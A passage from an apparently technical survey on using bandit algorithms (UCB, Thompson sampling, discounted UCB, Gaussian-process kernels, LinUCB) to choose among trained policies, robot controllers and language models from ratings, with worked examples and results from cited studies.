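A fixed test shows how quickly the required number of ratings grows. Suppose the developer wants to distinguish approval rates of 0.60 and 0.55, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm (two-sided) and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The number of ratings for each policy is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.60\times0.40+0.55\times0.45\,]}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}530.$$

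For rates of 0.60 and 0.70 it is about 350, and for 0.60 and 0.59 about 38,000. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the ratings.

A bandit method is still subject to this arithmetic, but it can avoid spending trials on differences that matter little. When two policies differ by 0.01, choosing the worse one for 10,000 trials loses 100 thumbs-up, so there is little reason to spend tens of thousands of trials finding out which is better. Large gaps also cause little loss, because the system detects them quickly. The largest losses come from intermediate gaps of around $\sqrt{K\ln T/T}$, which are too small to detect early but large enough to matter over the whole run. For three policies and 10,000 trials, that is about 0.05.

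### Discounting old scores

Ratings drift as users' wishes change, and a plain average of past ratings reacts slowly. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) simulates a choice among three options. The first succeeds 50 percent of the time and the second 30 percent throughout. The third succeeds 40 percent of the time until trial 3,000, 90 percent from then until trial 5,000, and 40 percent again after that.

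UCB1 responded quickly to the rise because it had rarely run the third option and still gave it a large bonus. After the drop, it took a very long time to return to the first option, since after 2,000 trials at 0.90, it takes another 8,000 at 0.40 to bring the average down to 0.50.

Discounted UCB gives a score from s trials ago the weight γ^s, with γ slightly below 1. It replaces the plain average and count with

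$$\hat{\mu}_\gamma(a)=\frac{1}{N_\gamma(a)}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{\,t-s}\,x_s\,\mathbf{1}\{a_s=a\},\qquad N_\gamma(a)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{\,t-s}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_s=a\},$$

where x_s is the score in trial s and the indicator is 1 if policy a ran in that trial and 0 otherwise. The bonus is $2\sqrt{\xi\ln n_\gamma/N_\gamma(a)}$ for scores in [0, 1], where n_γ is the total weight of all trials and ξ is a constant of about one half. When a policy stops running, its weight N_γ(a) shrinks and its bonus grows, so the system goes back to it from time to time. Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, is blunter. It uses only the last τ trials and forgets the rest.

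Both methods adjusted to the changes much faster than UCB1 in the simulation. They were also faster than Exp3.S, a version of Exp3 for changing conditions, although the researchers had tuned all three to the length of the run and the number of changes. In a second test, where the reward from one of two options rose and fell smoothly, UCB1 failed to follow the cycle at all.

With S abrupt changes, discounted UCB has regret of order $\sqrt{ST}\,\ln T$ if the developer knows S and T in advance and sets γ accordingly. Garivier and Moulines also prove that no method can guarantee regret below order √T when averages may change. A method with logarithmic regret when averages are stable must have regret of at least order T/ln T in some case where they change, because it runs the weaker policies too seldom to detect when one improves.

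For gradual drift, *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) sets the discount from a variation budget V, the total amount by which the averages may move over the whole run:

$$\gamma = 1-K^{-1/3}\,(T/V)^{-2/3}.$$

With three policies, 10,000 trials and a budget of 1, γ is 0.9985, and the weights add up to about 670 trials. Most developers will not know V, but they may be able to estimate it from earlier ratings of a policy that has been in use for some time.

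Discounting old scores makes the estimates less precise even when approval rates don't change. In the first simulation γ was 0.9975. An average with those weights is only about as precise as a plain average of the last 800 scores, and three policies have to share them. Separating an approval rate of 0.60 from one of 0.55 takes 1,530 ratings of each policy, so a system with this discount can't reliably tell them apart, no matter how long it runs. If approval rates shift every few hundred ratings, none of these rules can learn small differences between policies.

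The same method works for Thompson sampling, with the system multiplying the accumulated counts by γ before adding each new score. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) compares this with discounted UCB in simulations, using values of γ between 0.40 and 0.75 for Thompson sampling. At those values, the estimates rest on the equivalent of two to four trials, which may be enough in a fast-changing simulation but is far too few for thumbs ratings.

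### Choosing among five trained controllers

In 2023, Li and colleagues gave an early direct statement of this selection problem and solved it with UCB. They had trained the five controllers in each pool on the same logged data with CQL, an algorithm that penalizes high value estimates for actions missing from the data. The controllers differed only in the strength of that penalty. The score was task reward minus a penalty for disagreeing with the simulated expert. The table gives the score that UCB reached and each controller's average score over 20 test episodes, which was not available to UCB.

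| Task | No penalty | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 | UCB selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Hopper | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Walker2d | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Traffic lights | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The candidates' scores help explain why about 100 trials were enough. The worst controllers trailed the best by 0.45 or more, a gap that shows up within a few episodes. Several others were so close to the best that choosing them barely lowered the score. On traffic lights, the two leaders scored 0.78 and 0.79, so a result of 0.78 doesn't show that UCB found the better one. On Hopper, the trials gained nothing because the controller with the highest offline estimate was already the best.

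The controller trained without a penalty was the worst of the five on all four tasks. A developer who suspected this beforehand could have left it out and avoided spending trials on it. The authors say more generally that using prior knowledge to shorten the list reduces regret. They also argue that exploring among well-trained models is safer than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent may attempt dangerous actions. But their Hopper pool included a controller with a return of 39, while the others returned more than 3,300. That controller probably fell over almost immediately, and UCB had to run it at least once to estimate its return.

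The winner also depended on how heavily the score weighted the expert's disagreements. On HalfCheetah, the controller with a penalty of 1 earned 8,732 in task reward with 131 disagreements, and the one with a penalty of 5 earned 8,292 with 59. The second wins under the published weights. If each disagreement counted half as much, the first would win by 0.96 to 0.95.

### A walking robot on three terrains

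Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, moved the problem from simulation to a real four-legged robot. They trained two policies to earn a high average reward overall while also keeping the average reward in their worst episodes high. The worst episodes were the bottom 5 percent for one policy, which was very cautious, and the bottom 25 percent for the other. A third policy came from standard training, which did not include this second goal.

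The selection rule was a form of UCB whose bonus depends on the variance of each policy's scores. Its index is

$$\bar{\mu}(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat{\sigma}^2(a)\ln(3/\delta)}{n(a)}}+\frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{n(a)},$$

where σ̂² is the observed variance, R the range of possible scores and δ a small error probability that shrinks as the run goes on. A steady policy gets a small bonus, so the robot needs fewer trials to rule it out.

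The researchers ran seven trials of the whole selection process on each terrain, starting from scratch each time. They had also tested every policy separately, 15 times per terrain. The robot had to climb and cross the ramp at a set speed, and on the grass it had to stay upright for 80 seconds among hidden soccer cones.

| Terrain | Policy | Success | Reward per second | Share of choices after 5,000 steps |
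|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Very cautious | 100% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Flat | Moderately cautious | 100% | 1.31 | 0 |
| Flat | Standard | 100% | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Ramp | Very cautious | 55% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ramp | Moderately cautious | 70% | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Ramp | Standard | 30% | 1.18 | 0 |
| Grass | Very cautious | 85% | 1.01 | 0 |
| Grass | Moderately cautious | 60% | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| Grass | Standard | 55% | 1.09 | 0.47 |

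On flat ground and on the ramp, the system settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On the ramp it favoured the standard policy at first, which had 54 percent of the choices after 1,250 steps. On grass there was no clear winner. Zeng and Dixit attribute this to similar averages and high variance, but the top two policies on flat ground were about as close (a gap of 0.04, against 0.05 on grass), and their scores also varied considerably between runs. With seven trials, it's hard to tell how often the system would settle on the right policy on flat ground.

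A more serious problem appeared on grass, where the system ruled out the very cautious policy even though it had the highest success rate of the three. The score was the reward from training, not a human rating, and it mainly measured how well the robot followed speed commands, with deductions for jerky or tilted movement. Under the cautious policy, the robot stayed upright but moved slowly, and sometimes stopped when a foot got caught in a cone. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their selector does not account for this kind of risk or favour safer policies with lower rewards. The bandit worked as designed, but its choice would have been worse for a user who cared most about the robot staying upright.

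### When the pool is weak

Choosing among policies adds little if they perform about equally well or if none of them can do the task. *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both cases. The agent is a fixed language model with a memory of past episodes, and Thompson sampling chooses among five policies for selecting which memories the model reads. In the main test, the agent managed a portfolio of ten stocks and received a score, scaled between 0 and 1, that depended on its returns.

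To compare selection rules, the researchers recorded the scores each policy had earned in training and replayed them through simulated bandits.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Taking turns | 0.490 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.490 |
| UCB1 | 0.494 |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | 0.516 |
| Best fixed policy overall | 0.523 |
| Best fixed policy for each run, chosen in hindsight | 0.547 |

Thompson sampling did no better than taking turns. The five policies averaged between 0.451 and 0.523, and each run had only 140 training episodes. If UCB1 divides those episodes equally, its exploration bonus at the end is still 0.59 for every policy, about eight times the gap between the best and the worst, so it still chooses them almost equally often. Epsilon-greedy did better, probably because it settles early on the policy that is ahead. But even perfect selection would have gained only 0.057 over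 taking turns.

In a second test, on a larger problem, the system had to route each of 1,200 simulated support tickets to one of eight destinations. The last quarter of the tickets had deliberately ambiguous text, and the right destination depended on a technical field that none of the initial policies used. Thompson sampling routed 20.6 percent of these tickets correctly, and UCB1 routed 21.5 percent. When the system added a policy that used the field, about 20 tickets into the last quarter, accuracy for that quarter rose to 86.3 percent, and accuracy over all 1,200 tickets rose from 53.5 to 70.0 percent.

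The researchers designed the stream so that a policy was missing from the pool. The test therefore shows how much such a gap can hurt performance, but it doesn't measure how often a system will manage to fill one. In a third test, on sorting news articles, the existing policies already included a good one for every phase. Adding another barely changed accuracy, which was 25.3 percent with it and 25.4 percent without it.

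## Using logged data and similarity between policies

All the selection rules described so far treat policies as independent arms, so a trial of one policy doesn't change the estimates for the others. This matters little with three policies, but with 200 candidates and 100 trials, at least half of the pool is never tried. Large pools usually contain families of near-copies, such as policies that differ only in their random seed or in when their training stopped. A low score for one member of a family is a reason to expect low scores from the rest.

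### How one trial updates two estimates

Suppose the developer adds policy D to the assistant's pool. D was trained the same way as B but with a different seed. Before any ratings come in, the system models each policy's approval rate as normally distributed with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.10. It assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the rates of B and D, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.008. It treats C's rate as uncorrelated with both.

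B then runs 24 times and gets 18 thumbs-up, an average of 0.75. One thumbs rating has a variance of about 0.24, so an average of 24 has a variance of 0.01. The new estimates are

$$m_B = 0.60+\frac{0.010}{0.010+0.010}\,(0.75-0.60)=0.675,$$

$$m_D = 0.60+\frac{0.008}{0.010+0.010}\,(0.75-0.60)=0.660.$$

D's estimate rises four fifths as much as B's, even though no user has seen a reply from D. Its variance also falls, from 0.0100 to 0.0100 − 0.008²/0.020 = 0.0068. If the arms were independent, the covariance would be zero and D's estimate would stay at 0.60.

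| Policy | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 s.d. | Mean + 5 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24 | 0.675 | 0.071 | 0.816 | 1.029 |
| D | 0 | 0.660 | 0.082 | 0.825 | 1.072 |
| C | 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 1.100 |

A UCB rule that adds two standard deviations to each policy's estimated value runs D next, because D's estimate is nearly as high as B's and less certain. If the rule adds five standard deviations, it runs C, about which the data so far provide no information.

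### A kernel built from actions

Konyushkova and colleagues apply this update to large pools. They use a Gaussian process, which here is a joint normal distribution over the values of all the policies. The covariances come from a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two policies into a covariance. To measure the distance, they take 1,000 situations at random from the log, compute the action each policy would choose in each one, and average the differences. For a robot arm the difference is the distance between two vectors of motor commands. For a video game it is whether the two policies press different buttons. The kernel is

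$$k(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\sigma_k^2\,\exp\!\big(-\bar d(\pi_1,\pi_2)/\ell\big),$$

where d̄ is the average distance and ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. A distance of 0.22ℓ gives the correlation of 0.8 in the example. None of this uses up a trial, since it needs only the policies' outputs for recorded situations.

The log also supplies an off-policy estimate for every candidate, and the method counts each estimate as one more noisy observation of the policy's value. If ρ is the estimate, σ_ρ² its error variance, σ_r² the variance of a single score and n the number of trials, the combined observation is

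$$y=\frac{\rho/\sigma_\rho^2+\sum_i r_i/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_\rho^2+n/\sigma_r^2}.$$

An off-policy estimate with an error variance of 0.01 therefore counts as much as 24 thumbs ratings. Such estimates let the system rank the policies before the first trial and provide data for setting ℓ and the variances. Without them, the researchers had to start by running five policies at random.

The system then runs one episode with the policy whose mean plus five standard deviations is highest, updates every policy's estimate, refits ℓ and the variances, and repeats. At the end it recommends the policy with the highest mean. The aim is low simple regret.

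| Setting | Tasks | Trained policies per task | Pool in each experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated control, such as walking and swimming | 9 | up to 96 | 50 |
| Simulated robot arm with camera images | 4 | up to 256 | 200 |
| Atari games | 3 | 210 | 200 |
| Real robot arm stacking objects | 1 | 36 | 20 |

The two main baselines were choosing the policy with the highest off-policy estimate, and running all policies equally often while treating them as independent. In the simulations, the combined method soon had lower regret than either. On the robot-arm tasks, it cut the regret of the off-policy choice by more than half within 100 episodes. Running all policies equally often did worse than relying on the off-policy estimates at every budget tested, because the return from a single episode was noisier than an off-policy estimate.

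Removing one component at a time showed that each contributed. The kernel lowered regret in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. It helped most in large pools. Increasing the number of robot-arm policies from 25 to 200 added few new kinds of policy. With the larger pool, the equal test's regret after 100 episodes was much higher, while the kernel method's barely changed.

The advantage was smaller on the real robot. The off-policy estimates already ranked the policies very well, and the combined method needed nearly 200 evaluations, each with five stacking attempts, to improve on them. In a second robot test, the researchers used the kernel and the scores of the 36 policies to predict the values of 69 versions of the best one, saved at different points in its training. A model that treats the arms as independent could not make these predictions. The researchers ran the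 five most promising versions, and all five scored 1.6 to 5.0 percent higher than the previous best.

All of these scores were task rewards, not human ratings. The distance between policies would also be harder to define for an assistant, because two written answers can please the same users with almost no words in common, and adding a single "not" can reverse an answer's meaning.

### When the starting beliefs mislead

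Konyushkova and colleagues repeated the control tasks with eight methods of off-policy estimation and a budget of 50 episodes. The trials improved on the offline ranking every time. But some methods had large errors and tended to rank good policies below bad ones. With those methods, the system did worse than it would have without offline estimates.

Such errors do more damage when policies are similar. The statistical model assumes that the errors in the off-policy estimates are independent, but near-copies depart from the logged data in the same places and probably share their errors. If ten near-copies all have estimates that are 0.1 too high, the model treats these as ten independent estimates and gives them the combined weight of 240 thumbs ratings, although they hold little more information than one estimate.

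A misleading kernel can keep the best policy from ever running. Suppose C has been in service for a year and its approval rate of 0.50 is well established. A new policy, E, asks a clarifying question only when the request is ambiguous. The log comes from a pilot in which nearly all requests were ambiguous, so C and E behave almost identically on it, and the kernel gives them a correlation of 0.8. But most live requests are clear, and E would please 75 percent of users, more than any other policy in the pool.

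The system's estimate for E has a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.06. With an allowance of two standard deviations, E's index is 0.64. B's index starts at 0.80 and settles near its true rate of 0.70, so the system will probably never run E. With an allowance of five, E's index is 0.82, and the system first tries E once B has about 350 ratings. The wide allowance used by Konyushkova and colleagues therefore gives some protection against a bad kernel, but it also leads to more trials of policies that really are poor.

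Refitting the kernel during the run helps only if the system runs both members of some pairs of closely matched policies and finds that their scores differ. A developer who already has scores for some policies can check the kernel before the run by hiding some of those scores and predicting them from the rest. The researchers chose their kernel this way, but they did so on three of the nine control tasks they later used in the main test. Running randomly chosen policies in a small share of trials would guard against errors that the check misses.

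### Starting from other people's comparisons

Many developers have a record of which of two answers earlier raters preferred, and want to use it for a new user who will give scores. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this called warmPref-PS. The method also forms a chapter of *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025). WarmPref-PS assumes that the value of each option is a weighted sum of known features, and it learns the weights.

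Two numbers describe how far to trust the old raters. The first, deliberateness (β), measures how consistently they choose the option they value more. It multiplies both values in the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula. If the values are 0.70 and 0.60, the chance of preferring the better option is 52.5 percent when β is 1 and 73 percent when β is 10. The higher β is, the more each comparison changes the system's beliefs. Suppose the system thinks B is equally likely to be better or worse than A by 0.10. One comparison in favour of B changes the odds that B is better to 2.7 to 1 if β is 10, but only to 1.1 to 1 if β is 1. If β is 0, the raters choose at random and their comparisons don't change the system's beliefs.

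The second number, knowledgeability (λ), measures how close the raters' weights are to the right ones. Each weight differs from the right one by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ. Agnihotri and colleagues note that when the system serves one new user, λ can instead represent how closely that user's wishes match those of the people who made the old comparisons.

The method turns the old comparisons into a starting distribution over the weights, then applies Thompson sampling as the new user's scores arrive. Because the exact distribution is too hard to compute, the practical version adds random noise to the data, finds the weights that best fit the scores, comparisons and prior together, and uses those weights as its sample from the distribution.

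In simulations with synthetic data, warmPref-PS had a regret of 33 to 35, compared with 58 to 64 for Thompson sampling without the old comparisons. As few as five comparisons from a mediocre rater cut regret by 25 to 50 percent.

Logged data can mislead the system when the earlier raters want something different from the new user. Suppose each policy has its own feature, and the system's initial estimate of the difference in value between A and B is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A very large set of old comparisons shows that the earlier raters valued B 0.20 above A. With λ at 100, the usual setting in the simulations, the system estimates the new user's gap at 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.014, and almost never runs A. With λ at 7, it estimates the gap at 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and runs A in about 24 percent of the first trials.

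If the new user prefers short answers, the system with the high λ cannot easily detect this. Low scores for B also lower its estimate for A, because its estimates place A 0.20 below B with high confidence. More comparisons from the old raters don't help, since they only measure those raters' preferences more precisely.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested what happens when the method has the wrong β or λ, and when the raters don't follow the assumed choice rule. Performance fell, but the method still beat the baselines. In the test of λ, however, the true value was 1,000, so the old raters agreed almost perfectly with the new user. λ also can't describe a consistent difference, such as old raters who all liked longer answers than the new user does, because the errors in the model are random with an average of zero. A cautious developer would set λ low so that the user's own scores count for more.

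### Choosing among learned simulators

Similarity can also reduce the number of policies the developer has to train. In model-based reinforcement learning, the developer uses the log to build a dynamics model, a simulator that predicts the next situation and reward, and then trains a policy inside it. Saving the simulator at different points in training produces many versions. Developers usually either pick the version with the lowest prediction error on held-out data, or train a policy in each version and pick the one whose policy has the highest off-policy estimate.

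*Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called BOMS to choose among 150 simulators. In each round, BOMS picks one simulator, trains a policy in it, runs that policy in the real task (in this paper, a simulated benchmark) and updates a Gaussian process over all 150 simulators. BOMS trains at most 20 policies, whereas applying the method of Konyushkova and colleagues directly would require training 150 before the first trial.

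The kernel compares the simulators' predictions. Each simulator starts from the same 1,000 logged situations and predicts the next situation and the reward for the actions of the current round's policy. The distance between two simulators is the average difference between their predicted next situations plus α times the average difference between their predicted rewards. Predicting 5 or 20 steps ahead instead of one made the selection slower, probably because the simulators' errors build up.

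The table shows regret on a scale where 0 means matching the return of the best of the 150 policies and 100 means a return of zero. The second part of each task name identifies the log.

| Task | BOMS, 5 rounds | BOMS, 20 rounds | Lowest held-out error | Highest off-policy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium | 2.6 | 1.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 69.9 | 16.9 | 77.1 | 94.3 |
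| Walker2d, medium-expert | 91.8 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 19.4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 5.5 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 59.3 |
| Robot hand with pen, expert | 36.3 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 64.9 |
| Average of nine locomotion tasks | 27.7 | 15.7 | 46.5 | 42.2 |

After five rounds, BOMS had lower regret than both alternatives on 8 of the 13 tasks, and on 11 after 20 rounds. Yang and colleagues report significant gains with around 20 to 50 trajectories. On the locomotion tasks, five rounds use 25 trajectories and ten use 50, but the 20-round results used 100.

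BOMS starts from a random simulator and doesn't use off-policy estimates. On Walker2d with the medium-expert log, those estimates would have given it a much better start, but with the medium-replay log they would have pointed it towards some of the worst candidates. A developer can't tell beforehand which case applies.

The results also depended on the kernel weight α, although Yang and colleagues, who tried values of 0.1, 1 and 10, describe its influence as not significant. On Walker2d with the medium-expert log, regret after 20 rounds was 74.3 with α at 1 and 40.4 with α at 10. On Hopper with the medium-expert log, it was 13.1 with α at 1 and 40.3 with α at 0.1, where the last ten rounds brought no improvement. The best weight differed between tasks, and finding it requires trials, which the kernel is meant to reduce.

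### Candidates that improve during the comparison

Bozkurt and colleagues study a pool of policies in which running a policy also trains it, so the system has to use its limited trials on the policy that will perform best after training.

Suppose one candidate scores 60, 61 and 60 in its last three evaluations, and another scores 20, 30 and 40. A rule based on the average or latest score would select the first for training. If both trends continue for three more rounds, the second will reach 70 while the first stays at about 60.

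The paper gives an example in which even the expected result of the next round is a poor guide to which candidate to train. Each round of training produces a new version of the chosen candidate, and after three rounds the developer keeps the best version so far. Candidate 1 yields a version worth 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise one worth 0. Candidate 2 yields a version worth 3 or 2 with probability 0.1 each and otherwise one worth 0, so it averages only 0.5. Training candidate 1 every time gives an expected final value of about 1.00. The best plan is to train candidate 2 first and switch to candidate 1 only in the last round, if every version so far is worth 0. This raises the expected final value to 1.56. The developer loses little by waiting, because candidate 1 is almost certain to yield a version worth 1 in any round.

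The method that Bozkurt and colleagues propose fits a straight line to each candidate's most recent evaluations and extends it a few rounds ahead. It also computes a prediction interval, which is wide if the scores have jumped around. If ṽ is a candidate's forecast, s̃ the width of its interval and v* the best value that any version has reached, the system trains the candidate with the smallest

$$\frac{v^{*}-\tilde v}{\tilde s}.$$

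This candidate needs the least luck to beat the current record. Unlike the kernel methods, the rule does not use similarities between candidates, though the paper suggests adding them.

The researchers tested the rule on 23 simulated control datasets, each with 16 pretrained policies and a budget of one million steps. Each round used 4,000 steps for training and 1,000 for evaluation. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions, and 100 to the best version that any candidate would have reached if given the whole budget.

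| Method | All datasets | Hopper | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pretrained policy, no further training | 28.6 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 15.8 |
| Train one random candidate | 64.3 | 53.0 | 48.9 | 40.2 |
| Divide training equally | 63.1 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 22.2 |
| Forecast-based selection | 82.3 | 87.2 | 64.6 | 53.6 |

On Hopper, even the best pretrained policy was hardly better than random actions, so the initial scores were very little help in judging which candidate was worth training. The table omits the obvious alternative of testing all 16 policies briefly and then spending the rest of the budget on the leader. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from forecasting and how much from not choosing the candidate at random.

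The rule did least well on Swimmer and Ant, where candidates often showed no improvement for a long time before their scores rose. A straight line fitted to flat scores predicts more flat scores, and if the scores are also steady, the interval is narrow and the candidate appears unlikely to improve. When all the candidates are flat, the system may use the entire budget switching between them. With 750,000 steps instead of a million, the rule's average fell to 76.6, and it did clearly worse than training a single random candidate to the end on three of the datasets, from Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant.

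## Choosing a different policy for each request

The methods described so far choose one policy for all users, which can waste much of the pool's potential. Suppose half of the assistant's users ask coding questions, the other half seek comfort, and the approval rates differ between the two groups.

| Policy | Coding question | Request for comfort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, brief | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
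| B, at length with reasons | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C, clarifying question first | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Running B for every request pleases 70 percent of users, while sending coding questions to A and requests for comfort to B pleases 77.5 percent. UCB1 and Thompson sampling with Beta beliefs cannot learn to do this, because they keep only one record per policy.

The context is what the system knows before it chooses a policy, such as the text of the request. Contextual bandit methods use the context to make each choice, and their regret compares that choice with the best policy for that request. If requests fell into two clear types, the developer could run a separate bandit for each, but real requests are harder to sort, and every new type would start with no ratings.

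### Linear UCB

Linear UCB (LinUCB) describes each request by a list of d numbers, its features x. For text, the features usually come from an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. LinUCB assumes that policy a's expected score is a weighted sum of the features, $x^\top\theta_a$. The weights θ_a are unknown and differ between policies.

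The system estimates the weights by ridge regression. It looks for the weights that minimize the squared prediction errors plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector, a penalty that keeps the estimates modest while data are scarce. If r_s is the score in trial s and the sums cover only the trials in which policy a ran, the solution is

$$V_a=\lambda I+\sum_s x_s x_s^{\top},\qquad z_a=\sum_s r_s x_s,\qquad \hat\theta_a=V_a^{-1}z_a.$$

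The matrix V_a records which kinds of request policy a has already served. It also determines the confidence set, which contains all the weights θ that satisfy

$$(\theta-\hat\theta_a)^{\top}V_a(\theta-\hat\theta_a)\le\alpha^2.$$

With two features, this set is an ellipse around the estimate. It is narrow in directions that past requests covered well and wide in the others. For the set to contain the true weights with probability 1 − δ after n trials, it is enough to choose

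$$\alpha=\sqrt{\lambda}\,S+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)+d\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{nL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)},$$

where S is an upper limit on the length of the true weight vector, L is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors, and σ measures the noise (½ for thumbs ratings).

UCB now does what it did without context and gives each policy the highest score that the evidence still allows. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of $x^\top\theta$ over the confidence set is

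$$x^{\top}\hat\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}V_a^{-1}x}.$$

The first term is the prediction and the second is the bonus. If every request had a single feature equal to 1, the bonus would be $\alpha/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$, which shrinks as the number of trials $n$ grows, much as the earlier bonuses did.

### One choice worked through

Suppose the first feature is the share of a request that is technical, the second is the share that is emotional, and λ and α are both 1. Policy A has received 20 thumbs-up on 24 coding questions and 1 on 2 requests for comfort. V_A then has 25 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the estimated weights are 20/25 = 0.80 and 1/3 = 0.33. Policy B has received 6 thumbs-up on 9 coding questions and 14 on 19 requests for comfort, so its weights are 0.60 and 0.70.

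| New request | Index of A | Index of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 | 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92 | A |
| Comfort (0, 1) | 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91 | 0.70 + 0.22 = 0.92 | B |
| Half and half (0.5, 0.5) | 0.57 + 0.31 = 0.87 | 0.65 + 0.19 = 0.84 | A |

The third request might come from a programmer who is upset about losing a week's work. B has the higher predicted score, but the system runs A because it has little data on how A handles emotional requests. If the user presses thumbs-down, A's weights fall to 0.79 and 0.25, and its index for the same request drops to 0.81, so the next such request goes to B. This one rating changes the estimates for A on both kinds of request, which separate bandits could not do.

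An α of 1 is a practical choice. A 95 percent guarantee requires about 2.7 here, and at that value the system would also send the pure request for comfort to A. The guarantee also assumes that approval is linear in the features. If users like long answers only when a request is both technical and emotional, no weights on the two separate features can represent that preference, no matter how many ratings the system collects.

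### Routing among language models

A company with access to several language models can use a contextual bandit to decide which model answers each request, which is called routing. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives win rates for six models on a dataset of prompts whose answers GPT-4 had judged. The most successful model won only 32 percent of the time, and it was a version of GPT-4, so the judge may have favoured it.

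Routers often learn from benchmark logs that hold every model's score on every prompt. A deployed router gets only bandit feedback. BaRP, which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, trains on complete logs but reveals only the chosen model's score q and cost c. It combines them into one reward,

$$r=w_q\,q-w_c\min(c/\tau,1),$$

where the weights w_q and w_c add up to 1 and τ caps the cost. Suppose an expensive model has a score of 0.9 and a scaled cost of 0.8, and a cheap one has 0.7 and 0.1. With a cost weight of 0.2, the expensive model wins by 0.56 to 0.54. With a cost weight of 0.5, the cheap one wins by 0.30 to 0.05.

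BaRP's main version chooses a model with a small neural network instead of an upper confidence bound. The network takes the prompt's embedding and the two weights for quality and cost, and gives each model a probability. During training, the system draws a model from these probabilities, then makes that choice more likely if the reward was above the current batch's average and less likely if it was below. The weights vary at random during training, so an operator can later change the balance between quality and cost without retraining.

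| Method | Five familiar tasks | Three new tasks | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the largest model | 70.9% | 64.5% | $3.29 |
| RouterDC, trained on all models' scores | 63.7% | 44.6% | $0.79 |
| GraphRouter, trained on all models' scores | 65.4% | 52.5% | $0.94 |
| BaRP | 73.6% | 66.1% | $0.47 |

The scores came from exact matches with benchmark answers or from GPT-4's ratings, not from people. BaRP's clearest benefit is that it costs a seventh as much as the largest model. Nearly all of its quality gain on familiar tasks came from one question-answering dataset, where it scored 43.0 percent against the largest model's 29.2. On the other four, the two were within 1.3 points of each other. Both fully informed routers did worse than a rule that always calls the largest model, so beating them doesn't show that bandit feedback is as good as full feedback.

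The simulated feedback also gave the router more information than real users would. Training went through the same prompts 100 times, which let the router try different models on one prompt, whereas users seldom repeat a question so that the router can try another model. Once training ends, the router always picks the model to which it assigns the highest probability and no longer explores.

### Conversations that change after each answer

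A user who dislikes an answer often rephrases the request or adds a detail, so the next context depends on what the last model wrote. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies LinUCB to such conversations. The system chooses a model for the current context, and the user says whether the answer is satisfactory. If it isn't, the system builds a new context that includes the failed answer and chooses again, up to H times.

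The method does not try to predict how the conversation will develop. Poon and colleagues argue that predicting the next prompt could take as much reasoning as answering it. They measure myopic regret, which compares each choice with the best model for the current context. If the linear assumption holds, this regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{KdTH}$ over T conversations, ignoring logarithmic factors and the sizes of the features and weights.

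Low myopic regret doesn't guarantee good conversations. Suppose policy B satisfies 70 percent of users on the first attempt and 70 percent of the rest on the second, for a total of 91 percent. Policy C asks a clarifying question, which satisfies only 50 percent of users at first, but their replies let B satisfy 90 percent of the remaining users, for a total of 95 percent. Starting with C is better overall but has a myopic regret of 0.20 on the first step, while always running B may have none.

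In the theory, feedback is a yes or no from a user, but the experiments used benchmarks. Poon and colleagues report better accuracy and lower cost than existing routers.

### When the budget covers only some ratings

A developer may be able to afford only m ratings for T requests. Wei, Pal and colleagues let the system choose which answers people or a stronger language model will rate. The system stores its past answers and can request a rating for any of them later.

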